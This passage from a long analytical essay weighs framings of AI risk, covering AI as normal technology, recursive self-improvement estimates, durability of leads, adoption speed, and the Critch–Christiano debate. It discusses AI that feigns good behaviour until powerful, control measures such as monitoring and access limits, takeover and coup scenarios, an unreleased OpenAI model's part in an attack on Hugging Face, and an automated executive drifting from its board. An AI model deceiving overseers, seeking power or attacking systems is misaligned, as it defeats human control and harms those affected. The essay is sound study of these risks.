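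If adoption takes decades, regulators have time to learn from early failures. After automated trading contributed to a sudden stock market crash in 2010, for instance, regulators introduced circuit breakers that halt trading. Narayanan and Kapoor think regulation can also end races to cut corners on safety by making companies pay for the harm they cause, as it did in meatpacking, steamboat travel and aviation.

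"AI as Normal Technology" cites the history of self-driving cars as evidence that companies with poor safety records lose out to safer competitors. Uber, whose test car killed a pedestrian in 2018, had to sell its self-driving unit. Cruise lost its licence and fell behind Waymo, which has a reputation for caution and the best safety record. But social media companies faced similar competition and regulators did little, partly because it is much harder to prove that a recommendation algorithm harmed someone than that a car did. The essay's optimism therefore applies best to uses of AI where the victim and the cause are easy to identify. The essay excludes military AI because its capabilities are classified and its dynamics differ.

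### Reasons to doubt a sudden takeover

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely. They distinguish capability from power, which they define as the ability to change one's environment. People who fear superintelligence usually doubt that anyone could keep a highly capable system from gaining power, so they try to align its goals. Narayanan and Kapoor are more optimistic about limiting such a system's power and more doubtful about relying on alignment.

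Narayanan and Kapoor argue that organisations normally hand over important decisions only after a system has proved reliable in less important ones. A robot that stole paperclips because someone told it to fetch them quickly would be sent back to be fixed long before anyone let it run a factory. They add that people can use AI too, so a power-seeking system would have to outdo humans who use AI, not humans alone. In 2025 they predicted that AI would not do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading others to act against their own interests. If they are wrong about persuasion, human supervisors are a much weaker safeguard than they assume.

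Finally, they argue that people can control AI without first giving it the right values. An operator can limit a system to the data and tools it needs, make its actions reversible, audit it regularly, and use simpler programs to monitor it. These methods come from computer security and safety engineering, and companies can improve them without a scientific breakthrough.

A system that behaves well only until it has enough power would pass early tests. Narayanan and Kapoor regard such deception as an important engineering problem, and note that researchers can inspect a model's internals and use other AI systems to detect it. They call catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, meaning that its true probability may be zero and that research could settle the matter. They compare it to an asteroid that astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth, until further measurements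 resolved the question. The comparison supports more research, but astronomers knew which measurements would give the answer, while there is no agreed test that would show a future AI system could never take over.

According to the 2025 guide, AI's risks materialise when people deploy it, not when they develop it. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face counts against this part of the argument. OpenAI was still testing the agents, so no customer's caution about adopting them could have prevented the harm. The case for limiting power holds up better, since stricter limits on what the agents could reach might have stopped the attack.

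### From the leading laboratory to the adopters

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that national power depends more on spreading a general-purpose technology through the economy than on inventing it first. On his account, the United States rose to economic leadership in the late nineteenth century largely because it trained many engineers who could use new machinery across industries. Narayanan and Kapoor cite his finding that countries differ greatly in how well they spread innovations.

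Suppose, with invented numbers, that one country has the world's best AI, which raises output by 20% wherever people use it, but only a tenth of the economy uses it. Its rival's AI raises output by 15% and is used in six tenths of the economy. Total output rises by 2% in the first country and 9% in the second. If the first country doubled the benefit of its AI without spreading it further, its gain would still be only 4%.

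A government that accepts Ding's argument would worry less about which laboratory has the best model this month and spend more on technical training, digital records and a reliable electricity grid, all of which make AI more useful to ordinary organisations. But the argument concerns power that countries build up over decades. Following it would not protect a country from a rival that can turn a short lead in AI into a decisive military advantage before adoption has had time to matter.

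Under this framing, the people to watch are those who decide how to use AI. Sector regulators set the conditions for its use in medicine, aviation or finance, and clear rules can speed adoption as well as slow it. After the US Federal Aviation Administration set rules for small drones in 2016, the number of registered drones and certified pilots rose rapidly. Employers decide whether AI assists workers or replaces them, and who checks its output. Hospitals decide whether a model only transcribes a doctor's notes or also suggests a diagnosis, which carries far more risk. Schools and universities train the people who will use and supervise AI. Armies also belong on Dafoe's list, because civilian advances often have military uses, which makes arms control especially difficult.

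Safety researchers who follow this framing spend much of their time studying what happens outside the laboratory. A high score on a bar exam is poor evidence that a model can practise law, because lawyers must use judgement in cases with no single correct answer. Researchers can learn more by giving lawyers the finished product and measuring how the lawyers' work changes. Narayanan and Kapoor's *At a glance*, a list of their essays, includes studies of legal services and software engineering, work on how reliably AI agents perform, and a project that tests AI on long, messy tasks.

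Researchers who take this view want better data on incidents. The AI Incident Database collects its cases from news reports, so it contains what journalists found newsworthy. Little is known about how criminals use AI. These researchers also prioritize studying which jobs AI changes or removes, whether wages change as a result, and resilience, which is society's ability to limit damage and recover when something goes wrong. Much of this work needs economists, doctors and security engineers more than it needs access to a frontier model.

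Because so many scenarios are possible, Dafoe expects any detailed plan written years ahead to fail. He estimates that perhaps 80% of the value of AI governance research comes from things other than its written answers, mainly from producing more experts whom decision-makers trust when a crisis comes.

### Could AI remove the delays?

The main objection to comparing AI with electricity is that AI might redesign a factory, which electricity could not. If AI systems can do research, build products and run companies, they might shorten the stages that delayed electricity's impact for 40 years.

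Suppose a new method takes two years to develop, its applications take three and wide adoption takes five. If AI makes only the first stage ten times as fast, the total falls from 10 years to 8.2. If AI makes every stage ten times as fast, the total is one year. If half of the adoption time consists of clinical trials, construction and legislation that AI cannot speed up, and everything else is ten times as fast, the total is three years and three months. Faster AI research changes little by itself, so the dispute is mostly about how much of the later delay is fixed.

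Narayanan and Kapoor argued in the 2025 guide that the bottlenecks lie outside AI systems, so an AI that improves its own design cannot remove them. They also doubted that AI was close to recursive self-improvement, the feedback behind an intelligence explosion. In a footnote, they conceded that their thesis was more likely to be wrong if developers achieved recursive self-improvement.

Their answer is more convincing where the delay comes from physics or the law than where it comes from the habits of existing organisations. A new company staffed by AI would have no workers to retrain and could take customers from slower competitors, as in Critch's story of the production web. Narayanan and Kapoor's original essay warns AI developers against building "AI organizations" alongside traditional ones, because such organizations could give AI systems dangerous amounts of power. Human control would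 then depend partly on governments and companies choosing to preserve some of the delay.

In 2026 the journalist Derek Thompson praised the essay and accepted that AI's economic effects had so far looked normal, but he was much more worried about its misuse for cyberattacks and biological weapons. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed in their reply, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), that slow adoption does not restrain attackers. A criminal can use a new AI system against a hospital on the day the system is released, even if the hospital takes years to approve it for its own use. Narayanan and Kapoor's case on misuse depends instead on whether defenders gain more from AI than attackers do, and they expect schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies to be at real risk unless governments invest in protecting them.

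Narayanan has since stated more precisely what would change his mind. In a keynote to machine learning researchers, *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), he defended the framework as correct unless there is a discontinuity, for example through recursive self-improvement. In September 2026, responding to an Anthropic chart that tracked how much of the company's AI research its own models were doing, he argued that handing tasks to AI is a long way from an intelligence explosion. Many software teams already let AI write nearly all their code, yet they still need engineers and release products only moderately faster, and the benefit to users remains unclear. He expects people to keep doing the work that falls between tasks and that nobody can specify well enough to hand over.

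Narayanan thinks this human bottleneck is good for safety because it gives people regular chances to notice problems and intervene. A fully closed loop, in which AI develops its successors without people, could remove those chances. He considers such a loop a better target for regulation than how much computing power a model uses. His view here is close to that of people who fear a decisive strategic advantage, though he thinks that outcome is much less likely than they do.

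METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published in November, examined whether AI was speeding up the company's research. *Iron Makes Iron*, an essay by an OpenAI employee writing in a personal capacity, quotes its finding that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the earlier rate. *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, a summary of the debate, reports METR's guess that AI caused most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Cotra, who works at METR but not on this project, wrote that a naive extrapolation would imply superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds.

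Outsiders cannot check much of this. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and METR acknowledged that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations. Some sceptics attribute the progress to Anthropic's fast-growing spending on computing power. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration, but companies also use computing power for purposes other than training.

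If METR is right, Narayanan and Kapoor underestimated how soon AI would speed up work on AI methods. The finding is much weaker evidence about the later stages, because an AI company that tests its own software can change its working practices far more easily than a hospital can. It would be better evidence against their view if new capabilities came into routine use sooner in work where mistakes have serious consequences, which is why they want researchers to keep measuring adoption.

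## Will one actor pull far ahead, and how fast will AI spread?

A company that uses AI to speed up its own research does not have to wait for hospitals, banks or schools to change. AI could therefore advance very quickly inside a few companies while most of the economy adopts it slowly. To gain a decisive strategic advantage, a fast-moving developer would still have to stay ahead of its rivals and turn its lead into power over them.

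### Does AI research feed on itself?

In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development its model Claude does. The scale runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement). At AL4 Claude "leads", completing most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervises. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the share of work at AL4 rose from less than 1% in February to 26% in August, and none of the measured work reached AL5.

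Anthropic took these measurements itself, from Slack messages and other internal records. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledged that there is no standard method and that using AI systems to judge AI's work is risky. The share of tasks also doesn't measure how fast research progresses. If Claude took over a quarter of all tasks, but those tasks had filled only a twentieth of researchers' time, research would speed up by about 5%.

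Anthropic has reported no sustained doubling in the pace of its progress. In October 2026, METR found a probable doubling, but only for well-specified tasks.

Researchers disagree about how much AI would have to help them to double overall progress. Anthropic's staff estimated that Claude made them about four times as productive, and the company calculated that doubling progress would require roughly ten times the gain it observed. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* disputes this calculation and guesses that progress would double if AI made researchers' labour about five times as fast. On that estimate, a true fourfold gain would mean that progress was close to doubling.

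The fourfold figure is doubtful, however. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which assessed an earlier Anthropic report, METR pointed to its own research on how hard it is to get accurate answers from such surveys. METR also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that research could speed up substantially before AI automated all of it.

Public benchmarks give clearer evidence that AI progress has sped up than of what caused it. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines many benchmarks into a Capabilities Index. Its *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on this index has grown almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before. Coding agents can't explain a change that early, because Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, launched only in February 2025. Epoch notes that the change roughly coincided with the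 arrival of reasoning models and greater use of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from whether its attempts succeed.

The faster progress may also be limited to certain subjects. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found acceleration on three measures concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. It found none on a fourth measure, which gives models no outside tools and only five attempts to submit working code. Epoch had only about a year of data on this measure from before reasoning models appeared, so it could have missed a change.

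### When progress would sustain itself

In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine cleverer than any human could design still better machines, and that an intelligence explosion would certainly follow. That is not certain, because each improvement could be harder to find than the last. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) work out when the feedback would be strong enough to make an acceleration self-sustaining, meaning that it would continue without any growth in human staff, computing power or other outside inputs.

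The feedback has three links. Better algorithms make models more capable, more capable models add to research effort, and the extra effort produces better algorithms. Progress accelerates by itself if

r × e × c > 1

where:

- **r** is the percentage improvement in algorithms that comes from 1% more research effort.
- **e** is the proportional increase in research effort that comes from one more point on Epoch's index.
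- **c** is how strongly better algorithms raise the index. Cunningham and colleagues put it at about 6.5, so a 1% improvement in algorithms adds about 0.065 points.

They estimate r at about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. With these values, e must be above 0.15, which means each additional point on the index must make research at least 15% more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching to Opus 4.8 raised its research productivity by 15%.

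The evidence suggests a gain smaller than 15% a point. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the model Anthropic released alongside Claude Code. If research productivity rose fourfold over those 16 points, as the staff survey implies, the gain was about 9% a point. At 15% a point, productivity would have risen more than ninefold. Cunningham and colleagues think even the fourfold figure is very likely too high, but they also think the gain per point is rising.

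In a research note for METR (2026), two of the paper's nine economists called these estimates "very loose" and said they could not rule out an extended and rapid acceleration.

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) also concludes that AI has not reached the threshold but is probably approaching it. Its writers include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic. They cite an earlier version of the paper by Cunningham's team for this conclusion, so the two papers are not independent evidence about how close the threshold is.

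Chan and colleagues also estimate what could happen after AI had automated all AI research. Unless something else held research back, progress would then accelerate as long as r was above 1. A study by Ho and Whitfill put r between 1.2 and 1.9 in three areas of AI research. At those values, the pace of progress would rise tenfold within about 18 months.

The choice of r also affects the estimate for today's AI. If r is 1.9 instead of 1, the threshold falls from 15% to about 8% a point, slightly below the 9% implied by the staff survey. This comparison is rough, because Chan's team apply r only to research labour, while Cunningham's team also count computing power for experiments. But it shows that plausible assumptions can put today's AI either above or below the threshold.

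### What could stop the acceleration

More AI researchers would need more computing power for their experiments. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Whitfill and Wu tried to measure how far additional labour can make up for a shortage of computing power, but their results were inconclusive. According to Chan and colleagues, the limited data suggest that better software alone could not cause an intelligence explosion if useful experiments must grow in proportion to the largest models, but it still could if researchers can learn enough from small experiments.

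Training time is another limit. Training a frontier model can take three months or more. A company that had to finish each run before starting the next could complete only about four generations a year, however fast its AI researchers worked. It might avoid some of the delay by improving an existing model instead of training a new one, though nobody knows how much improvement is possible that way.

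Progress could also come in a spurt and then slow down, if AI can improve only part of the work. Suppose training has two parts that each use half the computing power. If AI made one part ten times as efficient, the total computing power needed would fall by 45%. If it made that part a thousand times as efficient, the total would still fall by just under 50%, because the other part would need as much as before.

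Cunningham and colleagues think self-sustaining acceleration is more likely in narrow capabilities than in broad ones. AI might become extremely good at software, mathematics and improving its own algorithms, but progress slowly in work whose results cannot be checked quickly. A developer with this kind of AI would be powerful in some areas, especially cyber operations, but could not outdo the rest of the world at everything.

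Politics could also interfere with frontier research, which may need many more data centres to keep accelerating. Local opposition led developers to cancel at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

Some forecasters think none of these obstacles will last long. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) cites *Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All*, a November 2026 update by Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project.

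Even an intelligence explosion might not produce one winner. If several companies reached the threshold within a few weeks of one another, they might all accelerate together. They would then race faster and have less time for safety testing, which is the danger that people who hold the structural framing emphasise.

### Do leads last?

Leads among publicly released models have been short. According to Epoch AI, the top model changed 17 times from February 2024 through June 2026, and the median model stayed on top for about seven weeks. Open models, which anyone can download and run, have also stayed fairly close to the best closed ones. Edwards and Emberson estimated the lag at four months in May 2026. Chan and colleagues cite this estimate when they suggest that the spread of technology could help preserve checks on power.

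The leading company does not always change when the top model does, because a company's new model can outscore its own previous one. Small differences in score are also uncertain, so a model that scores one or two points above another may not be better. For example, Epoch gave Gemini 3 Pro an index score of 154, with a confidence interval from 151.5 to 158.4.

Public rankings also leave out unreleased models. Developers use their newest systems internally first, and Chan and colleagues warn that a company could automate much of its research without outsiders noticing. Internal models have already had consequences, as when an unreleased OpenAI model was responsible for most of the activity in the Hugging Face attack.

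A short lead also matters more once progress speeds up. If the leader begins to advance ten times as fast, as in the estimate by Chan's team, a rival that stays four months behind will, within four months, trail by as much progress as now takes 40 months. Even a seven-week lead would equal about 16 months of progress at today's pace.

Open models would not close the gap completely, because users would still need computing power to run them. Chan and colleagues estimate that a single frontier developer already has enough computing power to run the equivalent of at least millions of top human researchers, if AI matched their ability at roughly today's running costs. A university with the same model might be able to run only a few hundred, so it would produce far less research.

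The short leads so far are therefore evidence against the decisive-strategic-advantage framing only as long as the pace stays close to what it is now. They fit the structural framing better, because a company that expects to lose first place in seven weeks has a strong reason to shorten a three-week safety test.

### Whether a technical lead becomes power

Even if a government gets years ahead in AI, its rivals may still have nuclear weapons, and only a few would need to work to do enormous damage to an attacker. Suppose a rival can launch 100 warheads and the leader has a 99% chance of stopping each one, independently of the others. The leader would have only a 37% chance of stopping all 100. To raise that to 95%, it would have to miss no more than about one warhead in 2,000 on average.

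The odds would improve if one action, such as a cyberattack on the rival's command system, could stop every warhead at once. Chan and colleagues name cyberspace as an area where a state could turn a modest lead into a decisive one, and cite Sulmeyer's *Artificial intelligence and the risk of strategic cyberattack*, a July 2026 report for the American research organisation RAND. But some nuclear forces can act even if they lose contact with their government. British submarine commanders carry sealed letters from the prime minister with instructions for this situation. An attacker would have to be confident that it had disabled these forces too, and it could not test the attack without warning the target.

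Attacks that depend on new hardware would take longer. In an analysis from Forethought, MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI to speed up mathematics and computer science more than fields that need slow or expensive experiments. A system to find submarines or intercept missiles would need sensors, factories and tests at sea. A leader might design one in weeks but then need years to build it, and during that time rivals could see some of the construction and respond. MacAskill and Moorhouse also think AI would probably make industry expand very rapidly, which would give rivals less time.

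AI could strengthen defence as well as attack. Chan and colleagues think that cyber defences could keep pace with cyberattacks, since AI can speed up both. Biology is different because a virus spreads by itself, whereas people have to manufacture vaccines and give them to one person at a time. Even if defences improve on average, they might still fail against the leading actor, because its rivals must defend themselves with weaker AI.

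The coups in Forethought's report on small groups seizing power require a much smaller technical lead than world domination, because nuclear weapons do not protect a government from its own officials. The framing has stronger evidence for a seizure of power inside one country than for one state subduing the rest. No one has observed either, and estimates of both depend on judgements about weapons and loyalties, which AI benchmarks do not measure.

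### How fast does use spread?

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that people had adopted AI faster than they adopted the personal computer, with at least 700 million using leading AI systems every week. In some countries more than half the population used AI, but across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America the share was probably below 10%.

People in richer countries use Claude more. Anthropic's Economic Index compared each country's use with the amount expected for its working-age population. Singapore used Claude 4.6 times as much as expected, while India used it 0.27 times as much and Nigeria 0.2 times. These figures cover only one company's product, but they suggest that the benefits of AI could spread unevenly even where anyone with an internet connection can use it.

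Firms have been slower to adopt AI. In US Census Bureau surveys, the share of firms using AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, according to figures that the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis and the economist Alex Tabarrok published in August 2026. At this rate, half of American firms would use AI in a little under five years. Adoption could speed up, because new technologies often spread faster once they become familiar. But the projection could also exaggerate AI's importance, because a yes-or-no question counts a firm that drafts a few emails with AI the same as one that has reorganised its work around it.

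Most firms that have adopted AI have noticed little change so far. In a survey of more than 5,000 executives by Yotzov and colleagues, cited by Cunningham and colleagues, nine in ten said AI had had no effect on their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three. AI agents could not yet do long tasks for much of the three years before the survey, so its results are better evidence about earlier systems than about the newest ones.

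Software is a harder test of the claim that adoption is slow, because programmers were among the first to use AI heavily. According to a September 2026 MIT Sloan article, Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no corresponding rise in downloads. Somebody still has to decide what to build, check the code, combine it with existing code and persuade people to use the result. Another study that Chan and colleagues cite found that many AI-written changes that passed a standard benchmark's tests would not be accepted into the real project.

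This result supports Narayanan and Kapoor's account, in which large gains at an early stage shrink before they reach users. It also weakens some of the evidence for fast AI research. Cunningham's team cite an eightfold rise from 2024 to mid-2026 in the lines of code each Anthropic engineer adds per day, a figure from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. If releases elsewhere rise far less than code does, research progress at Anthropic may also rise far less than its code output. But firms may need time to turn new code into products, and a count of releases leaves out improvements in quality.

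Some delays may come from rules that AI cannot change by working faster. MacAskill and Moorhouse give the example of Pfizer's COVID vaccine. A US advisory committee met to consider it almost a month after Pfizer announced its trial results, possibly because regulators must give at least 15 days' public notice of such meetings. A government could shorten the notice period, but people would have to make that decision.

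AI companies adopt their own products much faster than their customers do. In August 2026 about 30,000 AI agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. Slow adoption elsewhere would give regulators more time to learn from accidents, as the general-purpose-technology framing suggests. But it could also make a decisive advantage more likely by widening the gap between a few companies that use their best AI in every part of their work and governments that are still deciding how to buy it.

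Slow adoption could also hold back the leading companies. Their budgets come largely from investors who expect future revenue. If customers took decades to find profitable uses for AI, investors might stop paying for ever larger data centres before the research became self-sustaining.

### Observations that should change a reader's mind

The table lists observations that would be more likely if a particular framing were a good guide to the future.

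| Observation | Framing it supports |
|---|---|
| New models raise research productivity by well over 15% per index point, including in subjects where answers are hard to check | Decisive strategic advantage |
| One developer stays ahead through several rounds of rival releases, or open models fall a year or more behind | Decisive strategic advantage |
| Leads stay short, and companies cut back safety tests in order to release sooner | Structural |
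| Agents with many different owners do much of their business with one another, and failures spread between them | Ecological |
| Research speeds up and then stalls for lack of chips, data or experiments, while productivity rises gradually as firms reorganise | General-purpose technology |

These observations would be more informative together than separately. If research became self-sustaining, for instance, short leads would support the structural framing more than the decisive-strategic-advantage framing, while a steadily growing lead for one developer would do the reverse. If hospitals and banks put new capabilities into routine use within months, that would be evidence against the expectation that adoption takes decades, but it would leave open whether one developer could dominate.

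A record benchmark score gives little reason to favor one framing over another, because all four allow for rapid progress in what models can do. The number of tasks that AI leads at one company is only slightly more informative, unless the company also reports how much faster its research has become.

Companies could supply better evidence. Cunningham and colleagues ask them to publish how they divide research spending among people, experiments and AI workers. They also suggest a randomised trial to measure how much a more capable model adds to research productivity. Anthropic could, for example, give some teams Opus 4.8 and others Opus 4.7 for the same kind of research, then compare their results with the 15% threshold.

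## Is it enough to make each AI system safe?

Andrew Critch and Paul Christiano disagreed about how much danger would remain if several companies stayed close together in the race and each learned to make its AI do what its owners want. They argued in the comments on two of Critch's forum posts, a 2020 ranking of research areas and the 2021 post that describes the production web. Critch did not ask existing alignment researchers to change fields. Both thought that better alignment and better cooperation would help, but they disagreed about where one more researcher would do the most good.

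### How many people and how many systems

Much of the vocabulary comes from Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*. They sort research by how many people delegate a task and how many AI systems receive it, with the number of people first:

- **Single/single:** one person relies on one system, such as a patient who asks a chatbot about a prescription.
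- **Single/multi:** one person directs several systems, such as an editor whose agents research, write and check an article.
- **Multi/single:** several people share one system and may want different things from it, such as councillors who use one model to draft a budget.
- **Multi/multi:** many people each have their own systems, such as rival companies whose agents negotiate with one another.

If a company counts as one person, the agents that attacked Hugging Face were a single/multi case, because OpenAI ran them all.

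Critch and Krueger divide each group into research on understanding AI systems, instructing them and controlling them. Of their 29 research directions, 12 are single/single and four are multi/multi. They don't rank the directions, and they discuss possible harmful side effects of each, since none is sure to help if people deploy the results carelessly. Their risk scenarios include the release of a misaligned AI that nobody can stop, but also social conditions such as unsafe races to develop AI and people losing their economic value.

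### What companies will pay for

Critch published his own ranking later that year, in *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety*. About half of his motivation was a worry that alignment research, which usually concerns one person and one AI system, would not be enough to prevent extinction.

Critch thought companies would pay for much of this research anyway, because customers don't want products that fail in unfamiliar conditions or misunderstand requests. He therefore gave the lowest scores for helpfulness, 1 out of 10, to work on robustness and to preference learning, in which AI systems learn what people want from their choices and judgements. He expected extra progress in these areas mainly to bring products to market sooner, with companies learning just enough about people's preferences to sell them things.

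Christiano replied that this depends on how a company decides when a product is ready. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a system's reliability and speed both start at 2 points and rise by 1 point a year, and that alignment researchers could double the rate at which reliability improves. If the company waits for reliability to reach 5, as Critch assumed, the researchers bring the release forward from three years to 18 months, and the product is no more reliable. If the company waits until reliability and speed add up to 10, as Christiano thought more plausible, reliability at release rises from 5 to 6, but the release comes after two years instead of three, so society still has a year less to prepare.

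Critch answered that reliability matters so much in these decisions that treating it as the only factor is roughly right. In 2021 he added that companies would by default set the reliability threshold too low, protecting each owner's competitive position but not human survival. Christiano thought this conflicted with the production web scenario, in which companies adopt less reliable technology because it is more capable, and even their shareholders eventually lose out. They left the point unresolved, partly because much information about companies' plans is confidential.

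Critch wanted more researchers to prepare for what he called governance demands, meaning public pressure for AI to meet standards such as being fair or not causing extinction. A company can more easily dismiss a demand as impossible if the solution is ten years of research away than if it is one. Researchers who publish workable methods early, without exaggerating them, make it easier for legislators to require those methods.

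One reader, who had worked for a medical equipment company, doubted that legislators always need new research. Regulators already make such companies document every step of development and can keep a product off the market if the documentation isn't good enough. They could require the same of AI developers now.

Rohin Shah objected to the ranking itself. A demand such as "AI should be fair" is vague, so developers have to work out which behaviour would satisfy it, train the system to behave that way, and make sure it still does so in new situations. The training relies on methods close to preference learning, and the last step is a robustness problem. Critch's plan therefore needs progress in the two areas he ranked lowest, though he could reply that companies will make that progress.

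### Would aligned systems solve the remaining problems?

Christiano's main objection to the production web was that its companies fail their own shareholders. He asked why an aligned automated chief executive wouldn't explain to the board where things were heading and work to secure food and oxygen.

Critch replied that the board would already have told the AI system to stop holding such meetings. In his scenario, the system at first checks regularly that it is doing what the board wants. The checks slow the company down, so the board drops them, even though the system warns that its decisions will drift from the board's wishes. Every board would prefer that all companies keep the checks, but they never agree to do so.

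To Christiano, a system that drifts away from its owners unless they keep checking on it is a central example of misalignment. Critch treated alignment as a matter of degree and called the same system highly but imperfectly aligned. Their dispute is partly about words, but another commenter identified an underlying practical question of how much work the checks take. A rule requiring every company to do them might be enough if a small team could do one in a couple of days. But if each check took a large fraction of the effort needed to train the system, companies would need better alignment methods.

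Even slight misalignment could matter if AI systems make enough decisions. Critch calculated that people would need to be about 99.99994% sure that each of a million operations will be safe in order to be 55% sure that all of them will be. This applies if failures are independent and a single one would be fatal. Each operation can be much less reliable if people can notice and correct early mistakes.

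The two men also disagreed about how quickly anyone who spent money looking after people would lose ground to competitors. Christiano imagined saving 95% of his income in an economy that saves 99% on average. He estimated that his share of the economy would fall by about half while the economy grew 10,000-fold, so the extra spending could keep people safe and comfortable without putting him far behind. His point is stronger if wealth grows in proportion to the savings rate, because his share would then fall by only about a third. The gap in growth rates is far larger in the earlier example, where companies that refuse to automate lose nearly all their share within decades.

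Critch agreed that supporting humans would take few resources in the long run, but thought that ignoring them could give companies a real advantage early on. He imagined a country in which some businesses pursue only power and growth. They change too gradually to alarm regulators, and make the country productive enough to threaten a rival, which then allows similar businesses. Christiano asked why these companies would beat others that care about people but still invest for the future. Critch answered that companies with the same simple goal find it easier to cooperate. Christiano saw no reason for competition to favour such cooperation, since an American manufacturer that gave its best ideas to Chinese competitors would lose business to one that sold them. This is a weak point in Critch's story, because companies that all want to grow don't necessarily want one another to grow.

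Other commenters argued that aligned AI could help people cooperate. The alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy suggested that people could ask aligned systems to design more cooperative ones. The researcher Carl Shulman expected honest AI advisers to warn governments that a race would kill their leaders along with everyone else. A few governments hold most of the world's economic and military power, so only they would have to agree. Shulman thought that reasonably good alignment would remove well over half the risk.

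Critch was less hopeful. He saw at least a 10% chance that this century two or more cultures would gradually give up control of their technology until humans died out. He put the chance of a takeover by a single AI power at most at about 3%.

One commenter imagined a war that aligned advisers might fail to prevent. Two governments let AI systems make military threats on their behalf. The systems sincerely believe that automatic threats are the best strategy, but they are bad at bargaining, and the threats start a war too quickly for anyone to stop it. Shulman thought that a system powerful enough to control nuclear weapons would probably foresee this danger. The commenter replied that leaders might trust a system in war because it had done well at other tasks, and that research on cooperation might show them that this trust was a mistake.

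Some leaders already know about the danger without an AI adviser. Dario Amodei has called on his industry to slow down, but his company still develops frontier models. His position resembles that of Critch's boards, each of which would slow down if the others did. An aligned adviser could help him more by finding a way for rivals to verify one another's promises than by repeating the warning. It is uncertain whether the adviser could do so in time, and Shulman himself thought the more important coordination problems would arise earlier, among the people developing AI.

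Christiano also supported work on cooperation, but he preferred efforts to improve cooperation among existing people and institutions to most of the technical research that Critch recommended. Critch agreed that such efforts were valuable but thought new technology could help too, and gave blockchain contracts as a modest example.

### Shah's assessment

Shah reviewed both of Critch's posts in his *Alignment Newsletter*. He thought the production web story required failures of both alignment and coordination, and would stop being plausible if people prevented either. Suppose there is a 50% chance that alignment fails, and a 40% chance that coordination also fails if alignment does. The chance of disaster is then 20%, and cutting either figure by a tenth, to 45% or 36%, lowers it to 18%. The need for both failures is therefore no reason to prefer working on one over the other. That choice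 depends on how much one more researcher could reduce each probability.

Shah guessed that one more technical researcher would do somewhat more good in alignment. He also thought that, for any particular person, this difference mattered less than which subject interested them more, and Critch strongly agreed.

Shah and Critch may disagree mostly about governance. Shah was much more optimistic that existing institutions would handle problems other than misalignment. He had put the risk of an existential catastrophe from misalignment at 10% if people concerned about the long-term future did nothing extra, and he put it that low mainly because companies already had strong incentives to prevent it. One can therefore accept Critch's claim about incentives and still recommend alignment research, since companies could do most of the alignment research and still leave a 10% risk.

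### Two sets of scores

In 2022 another reader gave their own scores for the ten areas in Critch's post. The table compares the two sets of scores for helpfulness and adds Critch's scores for neglect. All scores are out of 10. The label "zero" means the simplest case in an area involves no people.

| Research area | People/systems | Helpfulness: Critch | Helpfulness: commenter | Neglect in 2020: Critch | Neglect in 2030: Critch's forecast |
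|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness in unfamiliar conditions | Zero/single | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Agent foundations (theory of how agents decide) | Zero/single | 3 | 5 | 8 | 7 |
| Multi-agent reinforcement learning (agents that learn by interacting) | Zero/multi | 2 | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| Preference learning | Single/single | 1 | 8 | 1 | 0 |
| Limiting side effects | Single/single | 4 | 7 | 5 | 4 |
| Human-robot interaction | Single/single | 6 | 1 | 4 | 3 |
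| Interpretability (how a model works inside) | Single/single | 8 | 9 | 6 | 2 |
| Fairness | Multi/single | 6 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Computational social choice (combining many people's preferences) | Multi/single | 7 | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| Accountability | Multi/multi | 8 | 6 | 7 | 5 |

These are two people's judgements. Critch called his scores entirely subjective, and the commenter made up the others on the spot.

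Critch's scores and the commenter's would still lead to very different budgets. If a funder divided £10 million among the research areas in proportion to their helpfulness scores, preference learning would get about £0.2 million on Critch's scores and £1.8 million on the commenter's. The three areas that involve several people (fairness, computational social choice and accountability) would together get about £4.6 million on Critch's scores and £2.5 million on the commenter's.

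Although Critch worried about groups of AI systems, he gave multi-agent reinforcement learning a low score because he expected companies to use this research mainly to deploy fleets of fast-moving machines. He thought the best projects might prevent conflicts between fleets, but even those could help machines collude or push people aside.

The two nearly agree about interpretability, so a funder could support it without deciding who was right about preference learning. Critch valued it partly because rival institutions and countries could cooperate more easily if they could see how one another's AI worked.

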